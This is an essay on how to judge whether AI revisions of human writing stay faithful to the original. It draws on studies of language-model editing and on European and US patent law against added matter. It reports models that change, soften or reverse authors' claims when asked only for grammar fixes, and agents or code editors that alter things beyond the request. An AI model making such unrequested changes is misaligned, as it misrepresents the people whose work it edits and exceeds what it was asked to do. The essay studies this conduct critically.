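# Keeping AI revisions faithful to the original intent of a human's work

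## Revision, intent and the original document

People now often ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to correct or improve emails, essays, computer programs and plans. A revision is faithful if it makes the change the person asked for and otherwise leaves the work's claims unchanged. This is hard to judge because a complete rewording can preserve a claim that changing one word would reverse. Patent law has dealt with a related problem for decades. Applicants may rewrite an application after filing it but may not add to what they first disclosed, and patent offices and courts have developed detailed tests for whether a revision adds something new.

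### A grammar check that changed the argument

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude model told to correct the grammar returned a version in which "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

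The student's sentences had almost no grammatical errors. The edit removed "perhaps", which made a tentative conclusion definite. It also reversed the comparison, so the argument no longer works, because drawbacks that do not outweigh the benefits are no reason to hold back. The "until" clause added a new condition. The edit also changed the student's prediction of "lingering tension" during the transition to tension lasting until production costs fall, although the student's passage never mentions production costs.

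The main experiment also gave the models a human expert's comments on each draft, and those comments could concern claims and evidence as well as wording. A model might therefore have received both a narrow request and broad suggestions. That could explain some of the new material, but it hardly explains the reversed comparison.

### Three senses of intent

Whether the model respected the student's intent depends on whether "intent" means what the student wrote, meant, or asked the model to do.

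Suppose an engineer types "The bridge probably need new bearings by 2031", meaning to type 2030, and asks an AI model to fix the grammar. Changing "need" to "needs" does what the engineer asked, though the sentence still has the wrong year. Changing 2031 to 2030 would produce the sentence the engineer had in mind, but nothing in the sentence supports the change and the request doesn't cover it. Deleting "probably" would depart from the text, the engineer's thought and the request. If the engineer had asked for a more confident tone, deleting "probably" might fulfill the request, but the sentence would still assert more than the engineer wrote and perhaps more than the engineer believes.

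The text and the request are easier to check than the author's intent, because anyone can read them, while the editor has to infer what the author meant. Sometimes the author hasn't fully decided, which is one reason people ask for help with a draft.

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf the AI acts, who in most revisions is the author. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word for the people whose instructions a model should give weight to, and distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests matter but who give no instructions. The *original* is the version of the work against which someone judges the revision. The *instruction* is what the principal asked the AI to change, as distinct from what the work says. A *commitment* is something a text asserts, including its stated certainty,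 frequency, precision and conditions. The engineer's "probably" and "by 2031" are parts of commitments, as is the student's "perhaps".

An instruction usually covers more, or less, than its literal words. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In their example of reading too liberally, which is close to the student's case, a user asks for better flow in an essay and the model makes substantive edits to the content. They also want the model to consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to state, such as keeping a program in its current programming language. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle difficult cases, such as when moving a sentence to improve the flow makes an aside read as a reason.

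### Classes of edit

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on writing, defines an *edit intention* as the editor's goal in making an edit. Many of the classification schemes it reviews first separate edits that preserve meaning from edits that change it, a distinction composition researchers were already drawing around 1980.

Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, produced a widely used version. They collected successive versions of Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and news stories, and human annotators sorted 4,018 individual edits into classes:

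| Class | What the edit does | Example | Share of edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | Makes the text more formal, concise or readable | "made the paper better than before" becomes "improved the paper" | 39.9% |
| Fluency | Fixes grammatical errors | "markt" becomes "market" | 23.4% |
| Meaning-changed | Updates or adds information | An accuracy of 78% becomes 83% | 22.3% |
| Coherence | Links the text together more logically | Two sentences, "She works hard" and "She is successful", become one joined by "therefore" | 9.8% |
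| Style | Conveys the writer's preferences, including tone and emotion | The word "awfully" in "Everything was awfully rotten" | 3.2% |
| Other | Fits none of the above | A citation placeholder | 1.4% |

Du and colleagues classify edits for clarity, fluency, coherence and style as meaning-preserving. Their scheme is still in use, for instance in *Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (2026).

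However, the coherence example adds a claim, even though it is supposed to be a standard case of an edit that changes no meaning. "She works hard. She is successful" reports two facts, and "therefore" asserts that the first explains the second. Deleting the student's "perhaps" also changes the meaning, but an annotator could reasonably label the deletion a clarity edit because it makes the sentence more concise.

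The annotators disagreed a lot. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.36 at first and rose to 0.50 after linguists re-annotated the edits that had no majority label. Of the 1,601 clarity edits, 1,023 lacked a unanimous label. Du and colleagues also trained a classifier to apply the scheme automatically, but only 44% of the edits it flagged as meaning-changing belonged in that class. Newer models would probably do better, but their scores would depend on the same contested labels. Members of the same team later reported, in *Improving Iterative Text Revision by Learning Where to Edit* (2022), that many edits in the original dataset actually changed the meaning.

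Other researchers draw this boundary differently. Lan and colleagues describe a common scheme that counts simplification as a meaning-changing edit because it removes material or reduces complexity. The training data for *CoEdIT* (2023), a model that edits text on request, has simplification under clarity, and the model's developers deliberately focused on edits that do not change meaning. They turned the classes of edits into instructions such as "Fix the grammar" and "Make this text coherent". One style instruction is to make the phrase "The authors' exposé on nutrition studies" more neutral. Any neutral substitute for "exposé" drops the suggestion that the authors uncovered something hidden.

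The classes are useful for describing what kind of edit someone has made or requested, but much less useful for guaranteeing that commitments survived. They also don't show whether the edit was permitted. More than a fifth of the edits in the human data changed meaning, which was fine, since people revise partly because they have new results or have changed their minds. Changing the meaning is a problem when an editor does it without the principal having asked.

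### The parts and life of a patent application

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from commercially exploiting an invention for up to 20 years from the filing date. In return, the applicant must disclose the invention in full. The European Patent Office's brochure *European patents and the grant procedure* (2022) sets out what the application contains. The *description* explains the invention clearly and completely enough for a person skilled in the field to carry it out. The *claims* define, in terms of technical features, what the applicant wants to protect. The application also includes an abstract, which serves only as information, and may include drawings.

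For a European patent application, the original is the "content of the application as filed". The EPO's *General principles*, a chapter of its case law book, defines this as the description, the claims and the drawings, but not the abstract.

The office first checks that the papers are complete enough to receive a *filing date*, and that date determines which version counts as the original. It then searches for earlier documents that bear on whether the invention is new. It publishes the application 18 months after filing, or 18 months after the date of an earlier application the applicant relies on. If the applicant decides to continue, three examiners assess whether the invention meets the legal requirements.

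Most of the rewriting happens here. An examiner may object that a claim covers something already known, and the applicant may respond by adding a feature that narrows the claim. After the EPO grants a patent, competitors and others have nine months to oppose it. Under the EPO's guidelines, the office then rejects the opposition, maintains the patent in amended form, or revokes it. By then the public may have been reading the original text for years.

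### Why the law restricts amendment

Article 123(2) of the European Patent Convention, the treaty behind European patents, forbids amendments that go beyond the content of the application as filed. Content that goes beyond the original application is called *added matter*. The Enlarged Board of Appeal (1994), the European Patent Office's highest judicial body, explained the rule's purpose in decision G 1/93.

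The first concern is that, without the rule, an applicant could gain an unwarranted advantage by obtaining protection for something he had not properly disclosed, and perhaps had not even invented, by the filing date. The second is the legal security of third parties who rely on the filed text. A competitor might read an application that discloses only a metal hinge and design a plastic one. If the applicant could later change "metal" to "any material" and keep the old filing date, the competitor would infringe a claim that nobody could have foreseen from the application. The Board's examples of dangerous additions are new alternatives and generalisations of specific features.

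In the case behind G 1/93, an applicant had narrowed a claim during examination by requiring that a membrane be "substantially free of striae", or streaks. The application as filed did not support this requirement, so it could not stay in the patent. But the patent owner could not simply remove it, because Article 123(3) forbids broadening a patent's protection after grant. The owner offered to substitute "of substantially uniform thickness", which the application did support. However, a membrane of uniform thickness might still have streaks, so the substitute would have covered more than the granted claim.

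The Board admitted that the two rules together can operate "rather harshly" and catch an applicant in an "inescapable trap", but it enforced them anyway. It also held that an examiner's approval of the amendment makes no difference, because the applicant is ultimately responsible for the text.

The Board allowed one exception, based on the rule's purpose. An undisclosed feature is not added matter if it merely excludes part of what the original covered and makes no technical contribution to the invention, because the applicant then gains no unwarranted advantage and third parties lose nothing. Later boards have kept this exception narrow. The general standard is the disclosure test. As the EPO's *Standard for assessing compliance with Article 123(2) EPC* states it, an amendment must stay within what a skilled reader would derive directly and unambiguously from the whole document as filed.

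American law reaches a similar rule somewhat differently. Under the statute, "[n]o amendment shall introduce new matter into the disclosure of the invention." The court in *Neutrino Development Corp. v. Sonosite, Inc*, quoting an earlier appeal decision, explained that the rule ensures the applicant fully possessed the claimed invention on the filing date. *Disclosure*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for patent examiners, treats disclosure as what the public receives in return for the inventor's exclusive rights. The evidence of possession has to come from the document rather than the inventor's mind, so new claims must have support in the original specification.

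Of the three senses of intent, patent law relies mainly on what the author wrote. An applicant who meant to include something and left it out generally cannot add it later. This rule protects everyone else from an applicant who wants the amendment, and that reason does not automatically carry over to AI editing. When an AI model edits an essay, the author is usually the one who needs protecting, and the author is free to approve any addition. The concern behind the patent rule applies more directly to a contract that has already gone to the other side than to an essay nobody else has read, because third parties are relying on the contract.

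### Unrequested changes by AI agents

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, face a more general form of this problem. An *agent*, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, can complete its task and still change things nobody asked it to change. For example, Askell and colleagues say that a model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them, even though the user probably wants the whole program to work. If an agent rewrites three other functions without saying so, the program may well run, but the programmer may no longer know what is in it. Some researchers propose *impact penalties*, terms in an agent's objective that lower its score for changing the world beyond its task. Anyone designing such a penalty has to decide which changes count and what state of the world to compare the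 result with, much as a patent examiner needs a filed document and a rule for reading it.

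## How language models change the meaning of what they edit

Language models often change a text's claims when people ask them only to improve the writing. It is harder to establish how often, because two of the main studies of prose editing seem to disagree. Abdulhai and colleagues, who published the grammar check that reversed a student's argument, conclude that models consistently alter what writers meant. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, conclude that rewriting preserves a text's core content and mostly makes people's styles more alike.

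### Writing with a model at hand

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. In the group with AI access, 28 people wrote mostly by themselves and used the model for information or advice, or not at all. The other 27 had it generate a large part of their text.

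Another model then classified each essay as arguing for, arguing against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people without AI. Light users gave much the same ratings as people without AI.

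Random assignment determined who could use a model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people without a firm opinion may be the most likely to let it write their essay. In one published transcript, the writer first asked for ideas, and the model's list included the point that money matters less once basic needs are met. The writer then asked for an introduction arguing that people need money "to a certain extent" but that it can't bring true happiness by itself. The writer specified this balanced thesis, perhaps because the model had suggested it. Nobody knows what the heavy users would have argued on their own, so there are no originals to compare these essays with.

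The satisfaction ratings matter more for judging revisions, because they suggest that an author can approve a revision that isn't faithful. These writers were content with essays that they said did not sound like them. But they were paid $8 for an essay on an assigned question, and may have cared less than they would about their own work.

### The same drafts, revised by authors and by models

The 86 student essays about self-driving cars allow a better comparison, because each student also revised their own draft after reading an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with five kinds of instruction: general revision, "minimal" edits, grammar, completion and expansion.

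One student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and that improving human-driven cars would be a better use of time and energy. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, GPT-5-mini softened the prediction to "likely to be more of a hindrance than a help" and limited it to "the near term". It kept the recommendation about human-driven cars but added "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing of autonomous technologies", which the student had never endorsed. The student's own revision changed other parts of the essay but left this concluding paragraph unchanged.

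Authors changed their meaning too, sometimes drastically. In a first draft, another student weighed both sides and concluded that they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In the second draft, the student opposed the cars, writing that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society", and added an argument about lost jobs. GPT-5-mini's general revision of the same first draft included the statement "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". A measure of how much each revision changed could easily score the two alike, even though they moved the essay in opposite directions.

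To look for patterns across the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in varied directions. The models' general revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that no human essay occupied. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this, based on examples they read, as a shift toward supporting self-driving cars.

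The models also replaced far more vocabulary than the students did. On a measure that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often, the students' revisions typically scored 0.2 to 0.3, while the models' "minimal" edits averaged about 0.6. Those edits cut pronouns by 31 to 56%, largely by making first-person passages impersonal. The students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%.

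A third part of the study compared about 9,000 peer reviews that a detector classed as AI-written with 9,000 human ones, all from one machine learning conference. The AI-written reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The paper's abstract reports a difference of a full point, which doesn't match these averages. These results are about how models write reviews and have little bearing on how they edit.

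### What the instructions actually said

The "minimal" result is weaker than it sounds. The paper describes this instruction as asking for only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count," which doesn't ask for small changes. A model that rewrites the essay has followed that prompt, even if it has also changed claims it should have kept.

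The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," was narrow and produced much smaller shifts. In one embedding model, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.29 for its "minimal" edits and 0.36 to 0.38 for its expansions.

The expert's comments also made a large difference. Measured with a second embedding model, the shifts from grammar edits were:

| Model | Without the expert's comments | With the comments |
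| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

The comments roughly tripled the effect, as one would expect if the models were acting on them as well as correcting grammar. The left-hand column is closer to what happens when a person pastes in an essay and asks only for a grammar check.

These distances have no natural unit and can't separate permitted changes from unwanted ones, so the argument depends heavily on the examples. They show that a model asked about grammar can change a conclusion, at least when it also has an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models frequently changed conclusions, but they illustrate this with examples and don't give a count, so the rate can't be determined.

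### Rewrites that score as nearly identical

Sourati and colleagues studied a wider range of writing. Their paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But the models they tested, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, are older than those in the essay study and have long been superseded.

The main editing experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. Sourati and colleagues used twelve prompts for ordinary improvements such as better grammar, clarity or flow, some with explicit instructions to preserve the meaning. To check whether the meaning was preserved, they computed the *cosine similarity* between the embeddings of each original and its rewrite, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. They did the same for essays,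 social media posts, news articles and political speeches. Overall, 87% of the scores were above 0.95.

Style changed more clearly. Sourati and colleagues gave each text a complexity score based on its range of vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words. Rewriting reduced the variance of these scores by 21 to 50%, so plain and elaborate writers sounded more alike. But when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount.

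Classifiers trained to predict an author's traits, such as age, personality and political affiliation, were also about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten texts, and they tended to misclassify authors as older, male or Democratic. Rewriting can remove signs of these traits without changing any claim, so this result is better evidence of lost voice than of altered meaning.

The evidence that meaning survived is weaker. Apart from the similarity scores, it comes from four of the researchers, who rated 20 pairs of Reddit stories on a three-point scale. The average was 2.97, where 3 meant that the information had "only minor differences". That is reassuring for fiction, but in a medical report or an argument, a change as small as "may" to "will" can matter much more.

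### How both results can hold

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. If two embeddings each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.95, the distance between them is about 0.32, since the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. The "minimal" edits moved the student essays about that far. The studies used different embedding models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a similarity of 0.95 and a shift of 0.3 could easily describe the same edit.

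The two studies make different comparisons. Sourati and colleagues had no baseline for their scores, such as the similarity of two different stories written from the same prompt, so it is hard to know how much change a score of 0.95 rules out. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with the writers' own revisions of the same drafts. Those essays were all about self-driving cars, which makes small differences in content easier to see. A shift that is modest in any single essay can still stand out when dozens of essays move the same way.

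A text can stay on the same subject while its claims change. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked small open-weight models to polish short messages before users sent them, while keeping their meaning. Llama 3.1 8B turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The new version keeps the prediction but drops the accusation and replaces "soon" with an unspecified time.

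Across all the messages, classifiers identified topic and sentiment about as well in Llama's versions as in the originals. But the correlation between a hostility classifier's ratings and human ratings fell to 42% of its original value. Retraining the classifier on polished messages recovered only 39% of the loss, which suggests that most of the information about hostility was no longer in the text. Many senders would be glad to lose an insult, and some ask for polishing for that reason. Still, the result shows that one part of a message can largely disappear while general measures of content barely change.

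An edit can also change a text's meaning by adding a claim, even if the topic stays the same. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "consequently" appears about 20 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing. Adding this word, like adding "therefore", can introduce a causal claim that the author never made.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, distinguishes preserving a passage's overall message from preserving its commitments. Kaliutau asked the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B to reword passages while retaining every factual proposition and qualification. Despite this clear instruction, a review of 24 rewrites found a possible unrequested shift in 20 of them, though the sample is small and others might judge some of the shifts differently.

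Sourati and colleagues are probably right that most rewrites keep the subject and the gist, but Abdulhai and colleagues are right that such rewrites can still change the conclusion. The second finding matters more for judging whether a revision is faithful, because a revision can score 0.97 for similarity even if it removes the author's "perhaps".

### Larger and newer models

All three models in the essay study came from their developers' smaller, cheaper ranges, and newer versions have since replaced them. Larger models might be better at leaving claims alone. The best available test is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, who measured how often a rewrite expresses more or less certainty than its source. They asked small and large models from the same companies to rewrite scientific findings as news and to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. These were the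 shares of rewrites in which certainty changed:

| Model | Findings as news | Radiology paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (large) | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (small) | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 46.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (small) | 75.3% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (larger) | 69.5% | 18.6% |

The larger models mostly did better, but the problem remained. Confident language is common in news writing, so the first column overstates what would happen in a light edit. Human journalists changed the certainty in 23.9% of cases when they wrote about the same findings, though they worked under different conditions. The radiology column is closer to ordinary editing, and there the large models still changed the certainty of roughly one sentence in four or five. A model made these judgments, and model judges make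 errors.

Most of the models raised certainty, as the Claude model did when it deleted the student's "perhaps", more often than they lowered it. But GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news rewrites about twice as often as it raised it, and GPT-5-mini's "in the near term" weakened its author's claim. A check only for overstatement would miss these cases.

Asking models to be faithful to the original helps somewhat. Belem and colleagues tested five models, most of them small, on paraphrasing scientific findings. When they added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty, the share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so they roughly cancelled out in the average, which hid the remaining errors.

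Models released since that June 2026 study may well do better, especially when the request is narrow, but the comparison between small and large models shows no steady trend that would help predict by how much. Models also do more than the task needs when they edit computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) documents cases where frontier models repaired the code successfully but also added checks and features or changed what the program returned.

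## Material added to the original

When GPT-5-mini added "cautious, well-regulated testing" to a student's essay against self-driving cars, the addition was easy to recognise because the student had written nothing like it. Additions are harder to judge when an editor spells out a step the author skipped, fixes a wrong number or updates an old term, because the editor can argue that the new words only express what the text already contained. Patent applicants often make the same argument, and the European Patent Office (EPO) uses the disclosure test to decide whether they are right. Under this test, an amended application may contain only what a skilled reader, using the common general knowledge of the filing date, would derive directly and unambiguously from the whole original.

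### Correcting a mistake

The test took its present form in two rulings of 19 November 1992 about errors. In the case behind G 11/91, the EPO's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 19 November 1992* (1993), Celtrix Laboratories had filed a protein sequence with the amino acid Glu at position 12 and wanted to change that amino acid to Gln. The examiners refused because the only support for the change was a third party's laboratory report.

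In earlier decisions, one board had accepted any evidence that immediately established what the applicant had intended to file, while another had allowed a correction only if a skilled reader would regard it as necessarily implied by the original documents. The EPO's President asked the Enlarged Board to resolve the conflict. In G 3/89, the EPO's *Opinion of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 19 November 1992* (1993), the Board held that the applicant's intention matters only so far as a skilled person could have recognised it from the application on the filing date.

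The Board set two conditions for a correction. The skilled reader must be able to see that the original is wrong without first seeing the correction, and must also see that only one replacement could have been meant. Any doubt on either point rules the correction out. A correction that passes is "strictly declaratory", meaning it states what the reader would have understood anyway. In an earlier case, a board had let an applicant change 163 to 136 in a temperature range. Such a correction could meet both conditions if the rest of the document made 163 impossible and 136 the only candidate.

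An AI model following this rule could not change 2031 to 2030 in the engineer's sentence about bridge bearings, even if it knew from the engineer's private notes that 2030 was the intended year. But the engineer, unlike a patent applicant, is free to change the year, so the model should leave it alone and mention the discrepancy.

### Subtracting from the original

In G 2/10, the EPO's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 30 August 2011* (2012), the Board confirmed that the same test governs amendments generally and called it the "gold" standard. The Scripps Research Institute had applied for a patent on DNA molecules that cut RNA at chosen sites. It wanted to exclude from its claim one version that the application had presented as part of the invention. It argued that, as a matter of logic, anyone who discloses a large group and singles out a smaller group within it has also disclosed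 the large group minus the smaller one.

The Board accepted that such an exclusion normally causes no problem, but it refused to make this a rule, because an exclusion might leave behind a subgroup that the application never singled out. A general teaching with a few examples does not disclose every narrower group it covers. The Board was also unwilling to object to a claim merely because it now contained less. The examiner has to decide in each case whether what remains presents the skilled reader with "new technical information".

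An AI can add a claim the author never made even when it uses only the author's own material. Suppose a manager writes that a company has five branches and describes last year's problems at two of them. If an AI praises "the three trouble-free branches" in its summary, the number is right, but the manager never said that the other three had no trouble.

The Unified Patent Court, which hears patent disputes for a group of EU countries, now applies the same test as the EPO. A board noted this in a decision reported in the EPO's *Article 123(2) CBE*, the French version of a chapter in its case law book.

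### The skilled reader and common general knowledge

The skilled reader reads with a technical task in mind. The EPO's case law book reports that one board complained that examiners had paid too much attention to the structure of the claims, when the application was addressed to a technical audience and not to a "philologist or logician". Another board held that neither new wording nor a purely semantic analysis of a passage proves that content was added. Anyone who objects to an amendment must identify the technical teaching it supposedly added.

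A useful rule for judging AI edits would be to have critics state the added commitment in a sentence, such as "the essay now recommends continued testing". A high count of replaced words wouldn't be enough. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models replace far more vocabulary than students do, but under this rule that would be a reason to look for added claims, not proof of any.

Common general knowledge is what people in the field ordinarily know. In G 11/91, the EPO's Enlarged Board allowed parties to prove it with any suitable evidence, not only documents. Material from outside the application can be used only to prove this knowledge. The Celtrix laboratory report could therefore have helped only by showing what people in the field generally knew on the filing date, which a single report would rarely do.

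The knowledge is also limited to helping the reader understand the document. It can't "enlarge or replace" what the document contains, according to a decision quoted in *Subject-matter merely rendered obvious by the content of the application*, a page on xepc.eu that reproduces part of the case law book. This limit matters for AI editing because language models contain a great deal of information about most subjects. A model revising a cardiologist's notes may use medical knowledge to read "MI" as a heart attack. If it also adds the standard treatment, it is putting outside knowledge into the notes, even if the advice is sound.

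### The filing date and the whole document

The reader has to interpret the application as of its filing date, without using later discoveries to fill in missing content or later changes in vocabulary to reinterpret its words. Under the same rule, a model revising the 2021 student essays today would have to leave out later developments in self-driving cars unless the author asked for an update.

Reading a text according to its date can also require changing its wording. Hughes (2026), in *Human definitions versus biological reality (T 630/24)*, notes that the eighteenth-century biologist Carl Linnaeus used the genus name *Felis* for almost every cat, while modern biologists have moved lions and tigers out of it. A modern edition that kept Linnaeus's word without comment would lead readers to think his statements covered fewer animals than they did. An AI model asked to modernise such a text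 would need to work out which animals the author meant before deciding whether to keep the name.

The *whole document* means the description, claims and drawings read together. It excludes any other paper, even one the applicant filed on the same day, including any *priority document* (an earlier application whose date the applicant relies on). A sentence's meaning depends on its context, so a model that edits a paragraph without seeing the rest of the work can't apply this part of the test. A definition or exception three pages earlier may determine what the paragraph means.

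### Bacteria classified in two ways

A recent patent case shows how much can depend on a neighbouring sentence. The University of Tokyo applied for a patent on bacteria that increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain excessive immune responses. In its application, it described the active ingredient as bacteria "belonging to the genus *Clostridium*" that had this effect, and added in the next sentence that the bacteria "preferably belong to the cluster XIVa or the cluster IV". The university later amended its main claim to cover bacteria from those clusters that had the effect, without requiring them to belong to the genus.

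A genus is a traditional category that biologists originally based on physical characteristics. The clusters group bacteria by descent, using the sequence of a particular gene. The two classifications overlap, but the clusters also include bacteria from other genera. The application disclosed bacteria in the genus that have the desired effect and, as a preferred subgroup, those that also belong to the two clusters. The amended claim covered all bacteria in the two clusters that have that effect, including those outside the genus.

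In T 630/24, the EPO's *Datasheet for the decision of 12 February 2026* (2026), the board rejected an amendment that left out the genus *Clostridium*. The university had argued that the sentence about clusters was a separate definition, but the board read "the bacteria" in it as the *Clostridium* bacteria described in the sentence before. The university also pointed out, correctly, that the clusters are broader than the genus. This weakened its case, because it meant that leaving out the genus added all the other genera in the clusters.

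The university also relied on the application as a whole, and the board went through the passages the university cited. Each passage limited the bacteria further, for instance to the genus or to part of a faecal sample. One passage discussed the clusters in connection with weight gain but did not address whether they affected regulatory T cells. Finally, the university offered to put the genus back into the claim. The board refused to consider this because the examiners had identified the missing feature in April 2023, and the university could have restored it then.

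The application already used both the old and the modern classification, and the board did not decide whether discoveries made after filing could justify replacing the old one with the modern one. Hughes concludes that the problem was the drafting, since the applicant could have described the bacteria by cluster alone from the start.

The reasoning still applies to AI edits that modernise a text. A model might replace an old category with one that scientists now consider more accurate. If the new category has different members, the edit changes what the author claimed, even if the science is better. The case also shows why it isn't enough for the new term to appear in the original. The original mentioned the clusters, but only as a further restriction on bacteria in the genus.

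### What the text implies

The EPO's *Article 123(2) EPC*, another part of the case law book, explains that what an application discloses "directly and unambiguously" can include things it only implies. One board described implicit disclosure as what any skilled person would consider necessarily implied by the application as a whole, for example because of basic scientific laws. Another defined it as a "clear and unambiguous consequence" of what the document explicitly states. If an application describes water boiling in an open pan at sea level, an amendment could probably mention that the water is at about 100°C.

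The same board distinguished implicit content from content that the document only makes obvious. An engineer who reads about a metal hinge may immediately think of a plastic one, but the document hasn't disclosed a plastic hinge. Counting every obvious variation as disclosed would expose competitors to the uncertainty that the rule is meant to prevent.

Even a fact that was true all along can be an addition. De Lange, in *Novelty, added subject-matter, and the 'gold standard'*, gives the example of a patent application that describes a compound but not one of its properties. Anyone who makes the compound will get the property too. But the fact that the compound has this property is technical information, so the applicant can't add it later unless the skilled reader would already have gathered it from the application.

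De Lange also cites a stricter example, T 1487/16. An earlier application gave two measurements of a material, 116 and 22, and a later one added that their ratio was 0.19. Whether the later application could keep the earlier date depended on the same disclosure test, and the board treated the ratio as added information. This is hard to reconcile with necessary implication, because the ratio follows from the two measurements. Perhaps the best explanation is that readers learn from the ratio that the two measurements are worth relating, which they could not have learned from the earlier text.

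The distinction between implied and obvious content may be the most useful part of the test for AI editing. Language models are trained to produce likely text, so their additions will often be what a knowledgeable reader would expect. The "therefore" that joined "She works hard" to "She is successful" is an obvious addition, but the two sentences don't imply it, since she might owe her success to luck.

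Few authors would feel misrepresented if an AI model added a correct percentage calculated from two figures already in their report. A strict rule against additions makes sense where a patent's date depends on whether anything was added. For an ordinary report, pointing out the addition would be enough, since the author could then decide whether the comparison belongs there.

### The novelty test and why it fails

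Examiners once used a seemingly simpler check for added matter, based on the test they already applied to decide whether a patent claim was new. In T 201/83, a board described the test for added matter as "basically a novelty test". The examiner treats the original application as somebody else's earlier publication. If the amended claim would be new compared with it, the applicant has added something.

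This works well when an applicant adds a detail. If the original mentions only metal wire, a claim to copper wire is new, so the amendment fails. But the method breaks down in the other direction, because a specific example is enough to stop a general claim from being new. Someone who has published a copper wire has published a metal wire. The following cases, two of them based on de Lange's examples, show the difference:

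| Original | Amended claim | Is the claim new compared with the original? | Does the original disclose the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metal wire | Copper wire | Yes | No |
| Copper wire | Metal wire | No | No |
| A range of 1 to 100 | A range of 2 to 99 | No | No |
| A compound, with no mention of its property | The compound with that property | No | Probably not |

The novelty test would catch only the first of these amendments.

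De Lange explains the mismatch by dividing each test into three steps. The examiner first interprets the claim and then identifies what the earlier document discloses, using the same standard in both tests. Only the third step, the comparison, differs. A claim lacks novelty if something in the earlier document falls within it, whereas an amended claim is acceptable only if the original discloses the same subject matter, neither broader nor narrower. The first step is also contentious. *New referral on claim interpretation and relevance of G1/24 to added matter* reports that a board has asked the Enlarged Board how far the description should guide claim interpretation.

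Boards tried to repair the novelty test before they largely gave it up. In T 194/84, a board proposed asking whether the change in content, rather than the amended claim, was new. A later board objected that any such test makes examiners answer hypothetical questions, when they could ask directly whether a reader would derive the amendment from the original. In its case law book, the EPO cites decisions calling the novelty test irrelevant, but also notes that the office's March 2022 guidelines still used it for added features. Elsewhere in the book, the EPO says such tests can give an indication but can't replace the disclosure test or lead to a different result.

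Automatic checks of AI edits could easily repeat the mistake. A natural check, whether the original implies the revision, would catch the deletion of the student's "perhaps", because "perhaps America is not ready" doesn't imply that America is not ready. But it would miss the edit that weakened another student's prediction from "will be" a hindrance to "likely to be" one, since a person who thinks something will happen also thinks it likely. Checking whether the revision implies the original would catch that change, so additions and omissions need checks in both directions. Removing features also raises other problems.

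### Possession of the invention in the United States

In American law, the ban on new matter in section 132 of the patent statute applies to changes to the disclosure, such as a new paragraph in the description. When an applicant amends the claims, the usual question is whether they meet the *written description requirement* in section 112, which requires the filed description to show that the inventor possessed what the claims now cover.

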